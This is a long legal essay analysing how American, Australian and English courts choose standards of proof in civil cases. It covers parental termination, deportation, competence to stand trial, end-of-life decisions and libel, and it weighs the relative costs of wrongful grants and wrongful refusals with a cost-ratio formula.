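Neither justice had figures on how often judges got these cases wrong. Stephen Scavuzzo, the county's lawyer, said that a state commission had studied case files in 1976 and found that errors under the preponderance standard considerably favoured parents. If so, judges were already requiring more proof than the statute did, as one justice said some commentators believed. Guggenheim replied that a higher standard would then do very little harm, and that if judges were not already so careful, it would protect children from needless separation. His argument overlooks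 the possibility that judges who already required more than a preponderance would respond to a stricter instruction by requiring still more, and refuse petitions they would previously have been right to grant.

Blackmun thought the state had little interest in a low standard. His list of 35 states that already used a higher one is less impressive than it sounds, because five of them, including Illinois and New York itself, required clear and convincing evidence in some kinds of termination case but not in cases like this one. The other 30 required it or its equivalent. Still, New York's judges knew how to apply the standard, which the state had to meet even to prove a traffic offence. Blackmun could not believe that it would burden the state to meet the same standard before ending parental rights as before suspending a driver's licence.

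### Irreversibility and the choice of the middle standard

Blackmun contrasted termination with juvenile delinquency findings, civil commitment, deportation and loss of citizenship, all of which officials can reverse at least to some degree. New York law let parents ask a court to set aside an order because of fraud or new evidence, but the county's lawyer conceded that nobody had ever used this provision to undo a finding of permanent neglect.

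Permanence makes a wrongful grant worse, and the state's freedom to file again makes a wrongful refusal less harmful, so both raise the cost ratio *r*. In civil commitment, by contrast, courts can correct either mistake. If the two kinds of case were otherwise alike, ending parental rights should require stronger proof than commitment does. Yet Blackmun chose the same minimum for ending parental rights as for commitment. Falk examined whether he should have gone further.

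Justice Blackmun's reasons for not requiring proof beyond a reasonable doubt came mostly from *Addington*. He was reluctant to use the criminal standard outside criminal law, and he doubted that the state's evidence could meet it. He gave absence of affection and lack of parental foresight as examples of things that are difficult to prove. Guggenheim had described the evidence differently, as ordinary facts from the agency's own files, such as whether the parents had visited. Both descriptions fit some cases. An agency could prove a year of missed visits beyond a reasonable doubt, but it could hardly prove that the parents showed no feeling during the visits they made. As with psychiatric evidence, accepting a false claim is no less harmful because such claims are hard to prove.

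Two other arguments defend the choice better. First, with only three standards available, cases with different cost ratios may have to share one. The formula gives a threshold of 80% if a wrongful commitment is four times as bad as a wrongful release, and about 86% if a wrongful termination is six times as bad as a wrongful refusal. A court could reasonably assign both to the middle standard. Second, Blackmun set only a minimum and left states free to require more, as New Hampshire and Louisiana already did by demanding proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

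He also exaggerated how much the permanent harm falls on one side. A state that loses can file another petition, but a young child who spends the intervening years in foster care also suffers a permanent loss. More than two and a half years passed between the county's first petition against the Santoskys and the order that ended their rights. Jed, who had never lived with them, was four by then.

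### Whose error counts

New York's appeals court had defended the preponderance standard as a balance between the rights of parents and child. Blackmun answered that if a court wrongly refuses to end the parents' rights, the child is left in an "uneasy status quo". The child is already in foster care, and the judge can keep him there, as the Santoskys' judge did after the first petition failed, so he does not go straight back to a dangerous home. But a wrongful termination needlessly destroys a family.

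Rehnquist thought the two mistakes could be equally bad. A child whose parents are unfit might return to abuse, as Tina's trial visit showed, or spend years moving between foster homes. He cited a commentator's figures for New York, where more than half of foster children had been in supposedly temporary care for over two years and more than 30% for over five.

Suppose a wrongful termination does 6 units of harm to the parents and 3 to the child, or 9 in all. The proof required then depends on how much a wrongful refusal to terminate harms the child.

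| Harm to the child from a wrongful refusal | Cost ratio | Probability required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 90% |
| 3 | 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 1 | 50% |

Blackmun's description of foster care belongs near the top of the table and Rehnquist's at the bottom. The two justices could agree completely about how terrible it is to lose a child and still reach different standards of proof.

The chance of adoption matters too, because a new permanent home is the main benefit of termination for a child. Guggenheim told the U.S. Supreme Court that adoption followed only about 60% of the time. If a wrongful refusal does 9 units of harm when adoption would have followed and none otherwise, the expected harm is 5.4. A wrongful termination is then about 1.7 times as harmful as a wrongful refusal, which moves the result from Rehnquist's position towards Blackmun's and makes the threshold 62.5%. This calculation is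 still generous to Rehnquist in one respect, because it leaves out the added harm to children whose parents wrongly lose their rights and who are never adopted.

Part of Blackmun's reasoning avoided comparing the harms of the two possible errors. He wrote that until the state proves unfitness, parents and child share an interest in preventing a mistaken termination. They do, but a child whose parents are unfit also has an interest in preventing a mistaken refusal to terminate, so Rehnquist was right to object. Weighing the harm of a mistaken refusal means assuming that the state's claim is true, just as it does for wrongful release in civil commitment. Blackmun's claim that foster care limits this harm is a proper answer, though it depends on how good the foster care is.

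Rehnquist also said that even if he had weighed the two harms differently, he would have let New York's legislature treat them as equal, since reasonable people disagree about such things. People still disagree about whether faster terminations and more adoptions help children in foster care, and Gottlieb (2024) cites both sides of that long dispute. In 2000, Guggenheim wrote that proposals of this kind would "gravely harm" these children.

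### One safeguard or the whole package

New York required clear and convincing evidence to take away a driver's licence but not to take away children, and during the argument a justice asked Scavuzzo whether the licence was more important. He said it was not, but the Court had to look at the "entire package" of protections. Parents got several hearings, with a lawyer, before one judge who followed the family from the first removal to the end, while a driver got only one hearing.

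Rehnquist based his dissent on the idea that careful procedures and strict requirements could make up for a lower standard of proof. The Santoskys had more than seven full hearings over the four and a half years between their children's removal and the final order. At oral argument, Rehnquist had asked whether parents would be better off with a brief hearing that ended in a routine statement that the evidence was clear and convincing. Guggenheim answered that a higher standard would make judges more careful and give appeals courts a stricter test.

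Blackmun rejected the package approach because he thought lawyers and hearings could not make up for a rule that requires a judge to act on conclusions the judge considers barely more likely than not. The cost-ratio formula supports him. Suppose *r* is 4 and the evidence makes neglect 60% likely. Granting the petition then has an expected cost of 1.6, and refusing it has an expected cost of 0.6. Those costs are the same however many hearings produced the 60%.

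Good procedures reduce the number of doubtful cases. If poor hearings leave 300 petitions at 60% probability, a preponderance standard causes 300 units of avoidable harm by granting them. If thorough hearings settle most of these cases and leave only 30 at 60%, it causes 30 units. The lower standard is a mistake either way, but a much smaller one when hearings are thorough. A judge deciding whether a state's system as a whole is unconstitutionally unfair could reasonably consider that difference.

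Some safeguards also change the ratio. If parents could reopen a termination within two years by showing that they had recovered from an addiction, a wrongful termination would do less harm and the best threshold would be lower. New York offered no such safeguard, so the package argument lacked what might have been its strongest support.

Scavuzzo also made a damaging concession. When a justice asked whether the state could end parental rights on mere probable cause, a very low standard, if it kept every other protection, he said no. He thereby accepted that a standard of proof can be too low whatever the other protections, which left only the question of where the minimum lies. But Rehnquist rightly pointed out that clear and convincing evidence would not make a thirty-minute hearing fair, so the justices could not settle what was fair to parents by setting the standard alone.

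### Why the standard is set in advance

A year earlier, in *Lassiter*, the Court had let trial judges decide case by case whether a poor parent needed a lawyer. Blackmun, Brennan, Marshall and Stevens dissented in *Lassiter*, then formed the *Santosky* majority with Powell, the only justice in both majorities. Blackmun distinguished the cases by saying that there is a presumption against appointing a lawyer unless a person may lose his physical liberty, but no similar presumption about the standard of proof.

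More practically, an appeals court can read a transcript and judge whether a lawyer would have made a difference. It is much harder to tell from the transcript how sure the judge was if he had to decide only whether neglect was more likely than not. Blackmun wanted the standard "calibrated in advance", in Guggenheim's phrase, so that both sides would know it. If judges could choose the standard for each family, a judge prejudiced against a mother could lower the proof required against her, as well as believe the evidence too readily.

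The drawback is that one standard has to cover both a baby whom several couples hope to adopt and a teenager who will probably never have a new family. Wrongly refusing to end parental rights harms the baby much more than the teenager. Legislatures can partly address this by setting different standards for different classes of cases. New York had already done so when it required clear and convincing evidence to end the rights of parents with a mental illness. Scavuzzo said the legislature wanted to protect these parents because the testimony against them was scientific. In *Addington*, Chief Justice Burger had instead treated the uncertainty of such testimony as a reason not to require proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

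### The Indian Child Welfare Act

In 1978, four years before *Santosky*, Congress passed the Indian Child Welfare Act, which sets the stricter standard of proof beyond a reasonable doubt before a state court can end the rights of an Indian child's parent. The House committee report called the removal of a child a penalty at least as great as a criminal one. The Act also aims to keep Indian children connected to their tribes, so a mistaken termination harms the tribe as well as the family. This added harm is a reason to give mistaken terminations more weight, relative to mistaken refusals to terminate, than in other cases.

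Blackmun answered that Congress had not considered the evidentiary problems that would arise if every termination required proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Another legislature might decide that this standard would keep too many neglected children from being adopted. That is a reason not to impose the standard on every state, but it does not explain why evidence of neglect should be strong enough to meet it for one group of families but not for others.

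The Act's standard applies to a prediction that keeping the child with the parent is likely to cause serious emotional or physical damage, but not necessarily to the other findings in the case. Lexis Legal News' *Nebraska Supreme Court* reports that the justices, ruling under that state's own version of the Act, held that a trial court was wrong to apply the criminal standard to whether a parent had abandoned the child. One adoption case can thus involve two standards of proof, so a lawyer has to check which one governs each finding.

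### Terminations since 1982

The Court sent the Santoskys' case back to New York without saying who should win. The new standard affected other cases at once. In *Matter of Deborah S.*, a 1982 decision that Alexi excerpts, a New York Family Court judge saw reasons to rule for the petitioner without a trial, but held that *Santosky* required him to refuse. The decision shows that the standard could change a ruling, but it doesn't show whether the family stayed together.

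Nobody seems to have measured the effect of *Santosky* nationally. Kelley (1999), in *The Effect of Federal Child Welfare Legislation on Termination of Parental Rights*, found that there were no national figures on terminations. Minnesota courts ended parental rights 603 times in 1996, which was 3.6% of the 16,684 cases in which officials had determined that abuse occurred. Those numbers are no measure of *Santosky*'s effect, because Minnesota's courts had required clear and convincing proof since at least 1978. A useful study would compare the dozen or so states that had to raise their standard with the others, before and after 1982. It would also have to follow the children whose parents kept their rights.

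Meanwhile, Congress changed what states do before a termination. *Aggravating Circumstances* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a 1980 law under which states had to make reasonable efforts to reunite families to receive federal money. Parents generally had 18 months to complete courses or treatment, with a review every six months. The Adoption and Safe Families Act of 1997 allowed agencies to skip these efforts in some cases, such as when a parent had killed another of their children or had already lost parental rights to the child's sibling. States then added their own grounds. California's list has 17 and Alaska's has 16. In these "bypass" cases, a parent can go almost directly from the finding of neglect to a termination hearing.

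Courts still apply clear and convincing evidence in these cases, and the Supreme Court has not reviewed whether it is enough. Maxwell argues that it is not, because the *Santosky* standard assumed a long process in which parents could show that they had improved. She would abolish the bypass or, failing that, narrow it and raise the standard of proof. Rehnquist thought that extra safeguards could excuse a lower standard, and Maxwell applies the same reasoning in reverse when she argues that missing safeguards call for a higher one. Her argument fits poorly with *Santosky*, where the majority refused to treat safeguards and the standard of proof as substitutes.

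Her argument about what parents have lost is stronger. Parents who complete a treatment programme create evidence of their fitness, and those whom the agency bypasses never get that chance. In New York in 1982, the state also had to prove that it had tried to help. Without that requirement, the same standard of proof protects parents less because the state has less to prove.

Raising the standard would not restore either protection. A court record can show beyond a reasonable doubt that a mother lost her rights to an older child ten years ago, but it does not show how she would care for a baby today. If an old order is enough to deny her help, even the criminal standard will not protect her from a wrong decision. Narrowing the grounds for bypass, or giving her time to show that she has changed, would protect her more. Differences between states also suggest that such rules matter a great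 deal. Maxwell reports that West Virginia gives parents the shortest average period of help and New York the longest. In 2021, 39.1% of children in West Virginia's system were placed for adoption, compared with 16.3% in New York. The two states' caseloads may differ in other ways, but both states must meet the *Santosky* standard.

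## When courts refuse or forbid a higher standard

Most American civil cases require only a preponderance of the evidence, even when the right in dispute matters a great deal to the people who claim it. Civil commitment and the termination of parental rights are exceptions. In some cases the Constitution forbids a higher standard, because the person who would have to meet it is the one who needs protection.

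### Overtime pay and the ordinary standard

E.M.D. Sales distributes food to grocery stores around Washington, D.C. Several sales representatives who managed stock and took orders in the stores sued the company for overtime pay under the Fair Labor Standards Act. The company did not deny that they worked more than 40 hours a week, but argued that they were outside salesmen, whom the Act exempts. An employer must prove that an exemption applies. The trial court found that the representatives mostly carried out sales that had already been made, and ruled that the company had not proved its case by clear and convincing evidence. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and nearby states, upheld the ruling because its own precedents required that standard. Six other appeals courts required only a preponderance of the evidence.

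In January 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the Fourth Circuit in *E.M.D. Sales v. Carrera*. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that a preponderance of the evidence was the usual civil standard when Congress passed the Fair Labor Standards Act and remains so today. Courts depart from it in three situations: when a statute calls for stronger proof, as patent law does; when the Constitution requires it, as in *Addington* and *Santosky*; and when the government takes "unusual coercive action" against an individual that is more drastic than making him pay money, such as stripping him of citizenship. The Court found that the overtime claim fit none of these.

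The employees argued that fair wages benefit the whole economy, not just the worker who sues. Kavanaugh replied that the public also has a strong interest in ending job discrimination, yet a preponderance of the evidence is enough in those cases. The employer's side also had some public interest behind it, since Congress had written the exemptions into the same Act. Denying a right by mistake is worse when the right is important, but that doesn't show that the opposite mistake is much less harmful.

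The employees also pointed out that workers cannot sign away their right to overtime. Kavanaugh saw no connection between this and the standard of proof. A criminal defendant can give up his right to a trial by pleading guilty, although the state would otherwise have to prove his guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. Some rights under federal labour law cannot be waived, yet employers can prove defences to claims based on those rights by a preponderance of the evidence.

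The employees' last argument was that employers control most of the evidence and that many workers are poor. Kavanaugh answered that both are also true in discrimination cases. But employers' control of the records is mainly a reason to give them the burden of proof, as the law already does, so that they lose if they produce nothing. It doesn't determine how sure a judge should be after seeing the records. It does suggest that a higher standard would cause fewer wrongful refusals than it otherwise might, because an employer with good records could prove most genuine exemptions convincingly. The employees still had to show that wrongly denying overtime is worse than wrongly awarding it.

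At oral argument in the U.S. Supreme Court, Kavanaugh suggested that a minimum wage is not "mere money" in the way that most damages are. Losing overtime pay may hurt a low-paid worker more than paying it by mistake hurts a large distributor. In his written opinion, Kavanaugh left the choice of standard to Congress and took its silence to mean a preponderance, as the Court had done in *Grogan*. He did not compare the harm to each side.

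Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, wrote separately that when neither Congress nor the Constitution supplies a standard, judges should look to the common-law rule that formed the background to the statute. In his view, that rule is usually a preponderance but occasionally something higher, and a judge who departs from it is taking sides in a policy debate. On this view, Justice Harlan's comparison of the two errors has little place in ordinary statutory cases, however useful it is to legislators.

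Gorsuch's approach also makes it harder to justify Kavanaugh's exception for coercive government action, which comes from cases where the Court chose the standard itself. Lisa Blatt, the company's lawyer, had suggested a possible justification. She argued that the Court had established by the 1950s that some grave deprivations require stronger proof, so Congress presumably knew that rule when it wrote later statutes.

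### Libel and the First Amendment

Thomas asked Blatt whether the Court had ever required clear and convincing evidence when only money was at stake, apart from cases about "actual malice". That line of cases began with *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964). The newspaper had printed an advertisement by civil rights supporters with some factual errors. L. B. Sullivan, a city commissioner in Montgomery, Alabama, sued for libel, and a jury awarded him $500,000. The Court overturned the award. It held that the First Amendment requires a public official to prove with "convincing clarity" that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

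The decision made libel harder to prove by changing what Sullivan had to establish and by raising the standard of proof. Both changes protected the newspaper because Sullivan had the burden of proof. When a court wrongly denies damages, an honest official can be left with a ruined reputation and no compensation, so the higher standard makes sense only if wrongly awarding damages does more harm.

The best reason to think so is that a mistaken award also affects people outside the case. An editor who sees a rival lose half a million dollars over an honest error may drop true stories that he cannot fully document. The argument for protecting recorded deeds is similar, because strangers rely on them. But leaving a deliberate lie about an official unpunished also harms people outside the case, namely voters.

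### Who a higher standard protects

Blatt told the justices that they had never let plaintiffs use the clear and convincing standard "as a sword". *Microsoft v. i4i*, a patent case, is a counterexample because the higher standard protected the plaintiff, who held the patent. A higher standard protects whichever party does not have the burden of proof.

A higher standard for one party also lowers how much belief the other side needs. If a party must show that his claim is at least 75% likely, his opponent wins whenever the opposite is more than 25% likely. A legislature that borrows the phrase "clear and convincing" from a law that protects individuals can therefore have the opposite effect.

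Due process forbids a state to try an incompetent defendant, one who cannot understand the proceedings or help his lawyer. Oklahoma presumed defendants competent unless they proved otherwise by clear and convincing evidence. In a footnote to *Cooper v. Oklahoma* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court suggested that Oklahoma and Connecticut may have adopted this rule in response to *Addington*. But the higher standard protected Frank Addington because Texas had the burden of proof, whereas Oklahoma put the burden on the defendant, so the same standard protected the state's interest in holding the trial.

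Oklahoma charged Cooper in 1989 with killing an 86-year-old man during a burglary. A judge first found him incompetent and sent him to a state hospital. About three months later, two state psychologists disagreed about his condition, and the judge ordered a trial. On its first day, another psychologist testified that Cooper was incompetent but could probably recover within six weeks with aggressive treatment. The judge did not dispute the diagnosis, but he let the trial continue. Cooper spent much of it crouching in the fetal position and talking to himself. The jury convicted him of murder, and he received a death sentence.

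The justices unanimously held that Oklahoma's rule violated due process because it allowed the state to try people who were more likely than not incompetent. Justice Stevens found no support for the higher standard in English cases going back to 1790, and only four of the 50 states used it. He also compared the harm from each kind of error. A defendant who is wrongly found competent may be unable to choose sensibly whether to plead guilty or testify, or to help his lawyer with many smaller decisions. If a court wrongly finds a defendant incompetent, the trial starts late and the state pays for his care, but the state can hold him in the meantime and correct the mistake at another hearing.

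Suppose "clear and convincing" means 75%. Under the cost-ratio formula, Oklahoma's rule would make sense only if wrongly delaying a trial were three times as bad as trying someone who could not defend himself. Stevens considered the first mistake "modest" and the second "dire", which implies that a wrongful delay is less bad than a wrongful trial. If a wrongful trial is four times as bad, the state should postpone the trial whenever the chance that the defendant is incompetent exceeds 20%.

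Stevens's reasoning therefore supports a stronger rule than the one he announced. In *Medina v. California* (1992), the Court had let states require defendants to prove incompetence by a preponderance, and he did not overturn that decision. The Court explained that who bears the burden under *Medina* matters only when the evidence on each side is equally strong. That is true, but under that rule a defendant with a 40% chance of being incompetent still goes to trial. Some states avoid this by making the prosecutor prove competence once a defendant has raised a credible doubt.

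Oklahoma's courts had defended the higher standard partly because defendants can fake mental illness. Stevens answered that few could fool professionals who observed them over time. He added that difficulty in finding the truth may justify giving one party the burden of proof, but does not justify an especially high standard as well.

### A patient's wish to end treatment

In January 1983 Nancy Cruzan lost control of her car on a Missouri road. Paramedics restored her heartbeat, but her brain had been without oxygen for an estimated 12 to 14 minutes. She entered a persistent vegetative state, with reflexes but no sign of significant thought. Medical experts testified that she might live another thirty years with a feeding tube. Her parents asked the hospital to stop feeding her, but it refused without a court's approval.

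A trial judge approved the request. About a year before the accident, Nancy had told a housemate that she would not want to live unless she could do so at least "halfway normally". Missouri's highest court reversed because it required either a formal living will or clear and convincing evidence of her wishes.

In *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Missouri's rule by five votes to four, holding that the Constitution allowed states to require clear and convincing evidence but did not oblige them to. Nancy Cruzan's parents had the burden of proof, and the hospital would go on feeding her if they failed to meet it. Unlike in most civil cases, a mistake in either direction would fall chiefly on the same person, because Nancy's life could be ended or prolonged against her wishes.

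Chief Justice Rehnquist thought Missouri could treat wrongly granting the request as the worse error. If a court wrongly allowed the tube to be removed, she would die and nobody could correct the mistake. If it wrongly left the tube in place, there would still be time for a medical advance, a change in the law or new evidence of what she wanted. He also thought Missouri could guard against relatives who might not act in a patient's interest, and against hearings at which nobody seriously opposed them. The higher standard usually protects an individual from the government, but Rehnquist thought the government could also use it to protect an individual's life.

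Justice Brennan, joined by Justices Marshall and Blackmun, replied that a mistake "in either direction is irrevocable". If Nancy would have refused treatment, each further year prolonged a condition she wanted to avoid, added to her family's suffering and distorted their memory of her. A later court could allow the tube to be removed but could not undo those harms. Justice Stevens dissented separately.

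Brennan also objected to calling continued feeding the status quo, because without the state's interference Nancy's family would have made the decision and she would have died. Missouri had picked continued treatment as the default and required no evidence that she wanted it. Surveys found that only 9% to 23% of Americans had put their treatment wishes in writing, so a rule that favoured formal documents would often ignore what patients wanted.

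Rehnquist was right that a mistaken refusal is easier to stop, though stopping it does not undo it, as Brennan correctly objected. How much the ease of stopping it matters depends on how likely a correction is. If a wrongful refusal would otherwise last thirty years, and a court has a 10% chance of correcting it each year, the mistake lasts a little under ten years on average. With a 2% chance, it lasts almost 23.

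Brennan thought new evidence "more hypothetical than plausible", but in this case it appeared within months. The Supreme Court case had publicised the search for witnesses, an advantage few families can expect, and former co-workers came forward to describe other conversations with Nancy. In December 1990 a Missouri judge found clear and convincing evidence of her wishes. Doctors removed the tube, and she died later that month after nearly eight years unconscious.

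Brennan suggested appointing a guardian to look for more evidence, instead of discounting the evidence the family already had. The trial court had appointed one, and that guardian thought ending treatment was in Nancy's best interests. Brennan also warned that Missouri's rule might lead to deaths, because doctors and relatives who fear they will never be able to stop a treatment may decide not to try it. A court counting errors under the higher standard would miss these deaths, because the patients would die before anyone filed a case.

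### Proving who is a child's father

Jean Marie Minnich, who was unmarried, gave birth to a son in May 1983. Three weeks later she sued Gregory Rivera for child support. A blood test put the probability that he was the father at 94.6%, and a Pennsylvania jury, applying the preponderance standard, found that he was. Rivera argued that if the Constitution required clear and convincing evidence to end the legal tie between parent and child, it must require the same to create one.

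Justice Stevens rejected this argument in his majority opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Rivera v. Minnich* (1987). The mother had the burden of proof, and the man would owe nothing if she failed to meet it. Stevens considered it roughly as harmful to make a man support another man's child as to leave the mother without help from the real father. Either error could also harm the child, who might have the wrong man named as his father or lose the right one's support.

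A mother who loses a paternity suit also normally cannot bring the same claim again, whereas a state that fails to end parental rights in a case like *Santosky* can try again. Wrongly rejecting the mother's claim is therefore about as permanent as wrongly accepting it, which supports dividing the risk of error equally.

Some of Stevens's reasoning was weaker. He wrote that a man has no legitimate right to avoid supporting his "natural child", but this assumes that he is the father, which the trial has to establish. Stevens also relied on a count of states. Most states that treated paternity as a civil matter used a preponderance, and he noted that whenever the Court had struck down a state's standard of proof as too low, most states already required more. He counted states again in *Cooper*. Widespread use shows that a standard is workable, and it is some evidence of how people weigh the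 two mistakes. But relying on it means that a person's constitutional protection can depend on what other legislatures have done.

Brennan, the only dissenter, thought the majority treated fatherhood too much like a debt. A man who loses a paternity case must support a child for at least 18 years and can go to jail for failing to pay. He may also come to see himself as a father, and others may see him as one who tried to escape his duty. Brennan argued that a higher standard would burden mothers little, because blood tests could usually satisfy it. It would matter mainly when no test results were available. But in those cases a mother may have little evidence except her own word, so the higher standard would defeat some true claims. Rivera might well have lost under either standard.

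### Citizenship and deportation

The government has the burden of proof when it tries to take away someone's citizenship or deport him. William Schneiderman became an American citizen in 1927. In 1939 the government sued to cancel his citizenship, claiming that as a Communist he had not been attached to the principles of the Constitution when he was naturalized. In *Schneiderman v. United States* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court required clear, unequivocal and convincing evidence, and held that a preponderance that left the issue in doubt was not enough. The Court had used almost the same words about land titles in 1887. People build their lives on citizenship, as they do on a land title, after an official has granted it.

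The U.S. Supreme Court extended this standard to deportation in *Woodby v. Immigration and Naturalization Service* (1966), which decided two cases together. One concerned Sherman, who had come from Poland in 1920 at age 14. More than forty years later, the government tried to deport him, alleging that he had slipped back into the country in 1938 after fighting in the Spanish Civil War. Its witness, recalling events from 27 years before, at first could not identify Sherman and admitted that he might be mistaken. Immigration officials were sure that Sherman had obtained a passport under a false name, but they only presumed that he had travelled on it.

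Justice Potter Stewart agreed that deportation is not a criminal punishment, but he thought the government should not be able to banish someone on the amount of proof that would decide a negligence case. Deportation can separate a person from everyone he knows, and it is often a greater immediate hardship than losing citizenship, which does not by itself remove anyone from the country. Stewart applied the higher standard to all deportation cases, however long the person had lived in the United States, and sent both cases back for officials to reconsider.

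Justice Tom Clark dissented because he thought Congress had already chosen the standard by requiring "reasonable, substantial, and probative evidence". Stewart read those words as mainly instructing judges who review deportation orders. A reviewing judge asks whether an official could reasonably have reached his conclusion, which does not settle how sure the official had to be. Harlan joined Clark's dissent, four years before his concurrence in *Winship*. Harlan's positions in the two cases are compatible, since a judge can want the standard to reflect the harm of each error and still think that Congress should weigh those harms.

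Congress has since written clear and convincing evidence into deportation law. In 1961 it set a lower standard for expatriation, in which a citizen loses nationality through a voluntary act such as swearing allegiance to another country. The government need only prove the act by a preponderance of the evidence, a rule the Court upheld in *Vance v. Terrazas* (1980). The higher standard still governs denaturalization, the revocation of citizenship obtained by naturalization, and the Court cited *Schneiderman* as current law in *E.M.D. Sales* in January 2025. That June, the Justice Department told its civil lawyers to prioritize denaturalization cases, though it cannot lower the standard of proof in them.

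### Immigration detention

The government may want to keep people in jail while it tries to deport them. An immigration judge can hold a bond hearing to decide whether a detainee is likely to be dangerous or to flee. In September 2018, the government jailed Ana Ruth Hernandez-Lara in New Hampshire. She had entered the country from El Salvador without permission in 2013. At her first bond hearing, she had to prove that she was neither dangerous nor likely to flee, and the judge refused to release her.

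A federal district court then ordered a second hearing, at which, according to the legal publication Lawfare, the government had to prove danger or flight risk by clear and convincing evidence. The same immigration judge released her, this time treating a vague Interpol notice as insufficient proof that she was dangerous. The University of Cincinnati Law Review's *‘Historic Decision’ Grants Some Undocumented Immigrants Presumption of Liberty Pending Removal Proceedings* (2021) attributes the different result to the shift in the burden of proof, but the standard also rose, which may have mattered at least as much.

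The government appealed. In *Hernandez-Lara v. Lyons* (2021), the First Circuit kept the burden of proof on the government, which could continue holding Hernandez-Lara only if it proved danger by clear and convincing evidence or flight risk by a preponderance of the evidence. The court applied the same rule to a detained man in *Doe v. Tompkins*. Federal courts make a similar distinction when deciding whether to jail criminal defendants before trial.

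The cost-ratio formula does not easily explain this division. A wrongly detained person loses the same freedom whether the judge mistakenly expected violence or flight, so suppose wrongful detention does 4 units of harm in either case. If releasing a dangerous person also does 4 units of harm, the threshold for danger is 50%. If releasing someone who then misses his hearing does only 1 unit, the threshold for flight risk is 80%. With these figures, flight risk would need stronger proof than danger, the opposite of what the First Circuit decided.

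There are other ways to defend the distinction. Judges may be more likely to exaggerate danger than flight risk, in which case a stricter standard for danger would offset their mistake. Detention before deportation exists partly to make sure people attend their hearings, so flight risk is closer to its purpose. And the detained person usually knows more than the government about his home, job and family ties. But as in the overtime case, better access to evidence is a stronger reason to make him produce it than to lower the government's standard of proof.

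Not every appeals court has agreed that the government must bear the burden. In *Miranda v. Garland* (2022), the Fourth Circuit upheld making the detained person prove that he should go free. In September 2025, the Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews immigration judges' decisions, ruled in *Matter of Yajure Hurtado* that those judges cannot grant bond to people who entered the country without inspection, as Hernandez-Lara had. The ruling made the standard of proof irrelevant for many people. Many federal district judges rejected this reading of the law and ordered bond hearings, but the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, accepted it in February 2026.

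## A single standard that asks for stronger evidence of graver claims

When an American court wants stronger proof in a civil case, it usually has to move from a preponderance to clear and convincing evidence. Courts in Australia, England and Canada recognise only one civil standard, the balance of probabilities, which corresponds to the American preponderance. Many of their judges have still wanted better evidence of a rape or a fraud than of a missed payment. They have argued, often in the same sentence, that grave wrongs are rarer than trivial ones and that a mistaken finding of a grave wrong does more harm. Only the greater harm is a reason to raise the standard of proof.

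### *Briginshaw* and the Australian rule

Clarice Briginshaw separated from her husband, Frederick, in 1935. By June 1937 she was living in a hotel in Tasmania under her maiden name. After a dance that month, a young bank clerk drove her home. Frederick sought a divorce in Victoria, claiming that she and the clerk had committed adultery that night. His case consisted of confessions the two had supposedly made, mostly to people gathering evidence for him. Both denied the adultery on oath.

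The trial judge in *Briginshaw v. Briginshaw* dismissed Frederick Briginshaw's petition for divorce because he was not satisfied beyond reasonable doubt. He wrote, "I do not know what to believe," but added that in a civil case he might well think the probabilities favoured the husband. In 1938, the High Court of Australia held that divorce law did not require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Four of the five judges still refused the divorce, and the fifth, Chief Justice John Latham, would only have ordered a new trial.

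Justice Owen Dixon, whose opinion became the influential one, denied that the common law had any standard between the civil and the criminal. A civil court need only be reasonably satisfied, but he thought that whether it is satisfied should depend on how serious the allegation is, how unlikely the event was to begin with, and how grave the consequences of the finding would be. Thin evidence may be enough to show on which of two dates an undisputed event took place, but not that someone did something deeply immoral. Justice George Rich wanted a "comfortable satisfaction" before a court found adultery.

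Dixon's list mixes two reasons for caution. The unlikelihood of an event affects how probable it is after the evidence is heard, whereas the consequences of a finding affect how probable it should be before a court acts. Dixon wrote that a judge must feel "an actual persuasion" that something happened, and may not just compare probabilities mechanically. On his reading, the trial judge perhaps thought adultery slightly more likely than not but never came to believe it, and was right to dismiss the petition. Justice Edward McTiernan said more bluntly that finding adultery merely because it was more probable than not was contrary to settled principle. That is, in effect, a higher standard of proof. The rarity of adultery cannot explain it, because a judge who thinks adultery more likely than not has already taken its rarity into account.

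The High Court of Australia kept to this approach in *Wright v. Wright* (1948), although the English Court of Appeal had just required proof of adultery beyond reasonable doubt. In *Rejfek v. McElroy* (1965), which Sterling Law reproduces, it confirmed that even an accusation of crime need only be proved to the court's reasonable satisfaction in a civil case. In *Neat Holdings v. Karajan* (1992), it attributed the old calls for "clear" proof of fraud to a belief that people do not ordinarily commit frauds or crimes. This argument rests on the rarity of such conduct, though the judges added that a court should not lightly find that someone has committed it.

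Section 140 of Australia's Evidence Act 1995 keeps the balance of probabilities as the standard of proof. Its second subsection requires the court to consider the nature of the claim or defence, the subject matter of the case and the gravity of the allegations. It does not specify whether gravity matters because grave acts are rare or because mistakes about them are harmful. The law firm McCabes describes a New South Wales court that declined to apply the *Briginshaw* principle and used these factors instead, because they effectively include it. Lawyers still cite *Briginshaw* constantly, and Stratton (2019) calls the principle very important to civil justice.

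Ben Roberts-Smith, a decorated former soldier, put the rule to a prominent test when he sued three newspapers over reports that he had taken part in murdering unarmed Afghans. In Australia a publisher that relies on truth has to prove it, so the gravity of the charge favoured the soldier. In 2023 Justice Anthony Besanko, applying section 140, still found that the newspapers had proved several of the murders on the balance of probabilities, and an appeals court upheld his decision in May 2025. American libel law, by contrast, favours the publisher when a public official sues, as in *New York Times v. Sullivan*.

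### From *Bater* to *Re B* in England

In *Bater v. Bater* (1950), a divorce case about cruelty, Lord Justice Denning wrote that the civil standard allows for degrees of probability, and that a court should require a higher degree for fraud than for negligence. In *Hornal v. Neuberger Products* (1956), a buyer said that a company director had falsely described a used lathe as reconditioned. The trial judge thought the claim was more likely than not to be true, but not proved beyond reasonable doubt. The Court of Appeal held that the civil standard was enough to prove the fraud. Lord Justice Morris added that the gravity of a charge is one of the circumstances a judge must weigh.

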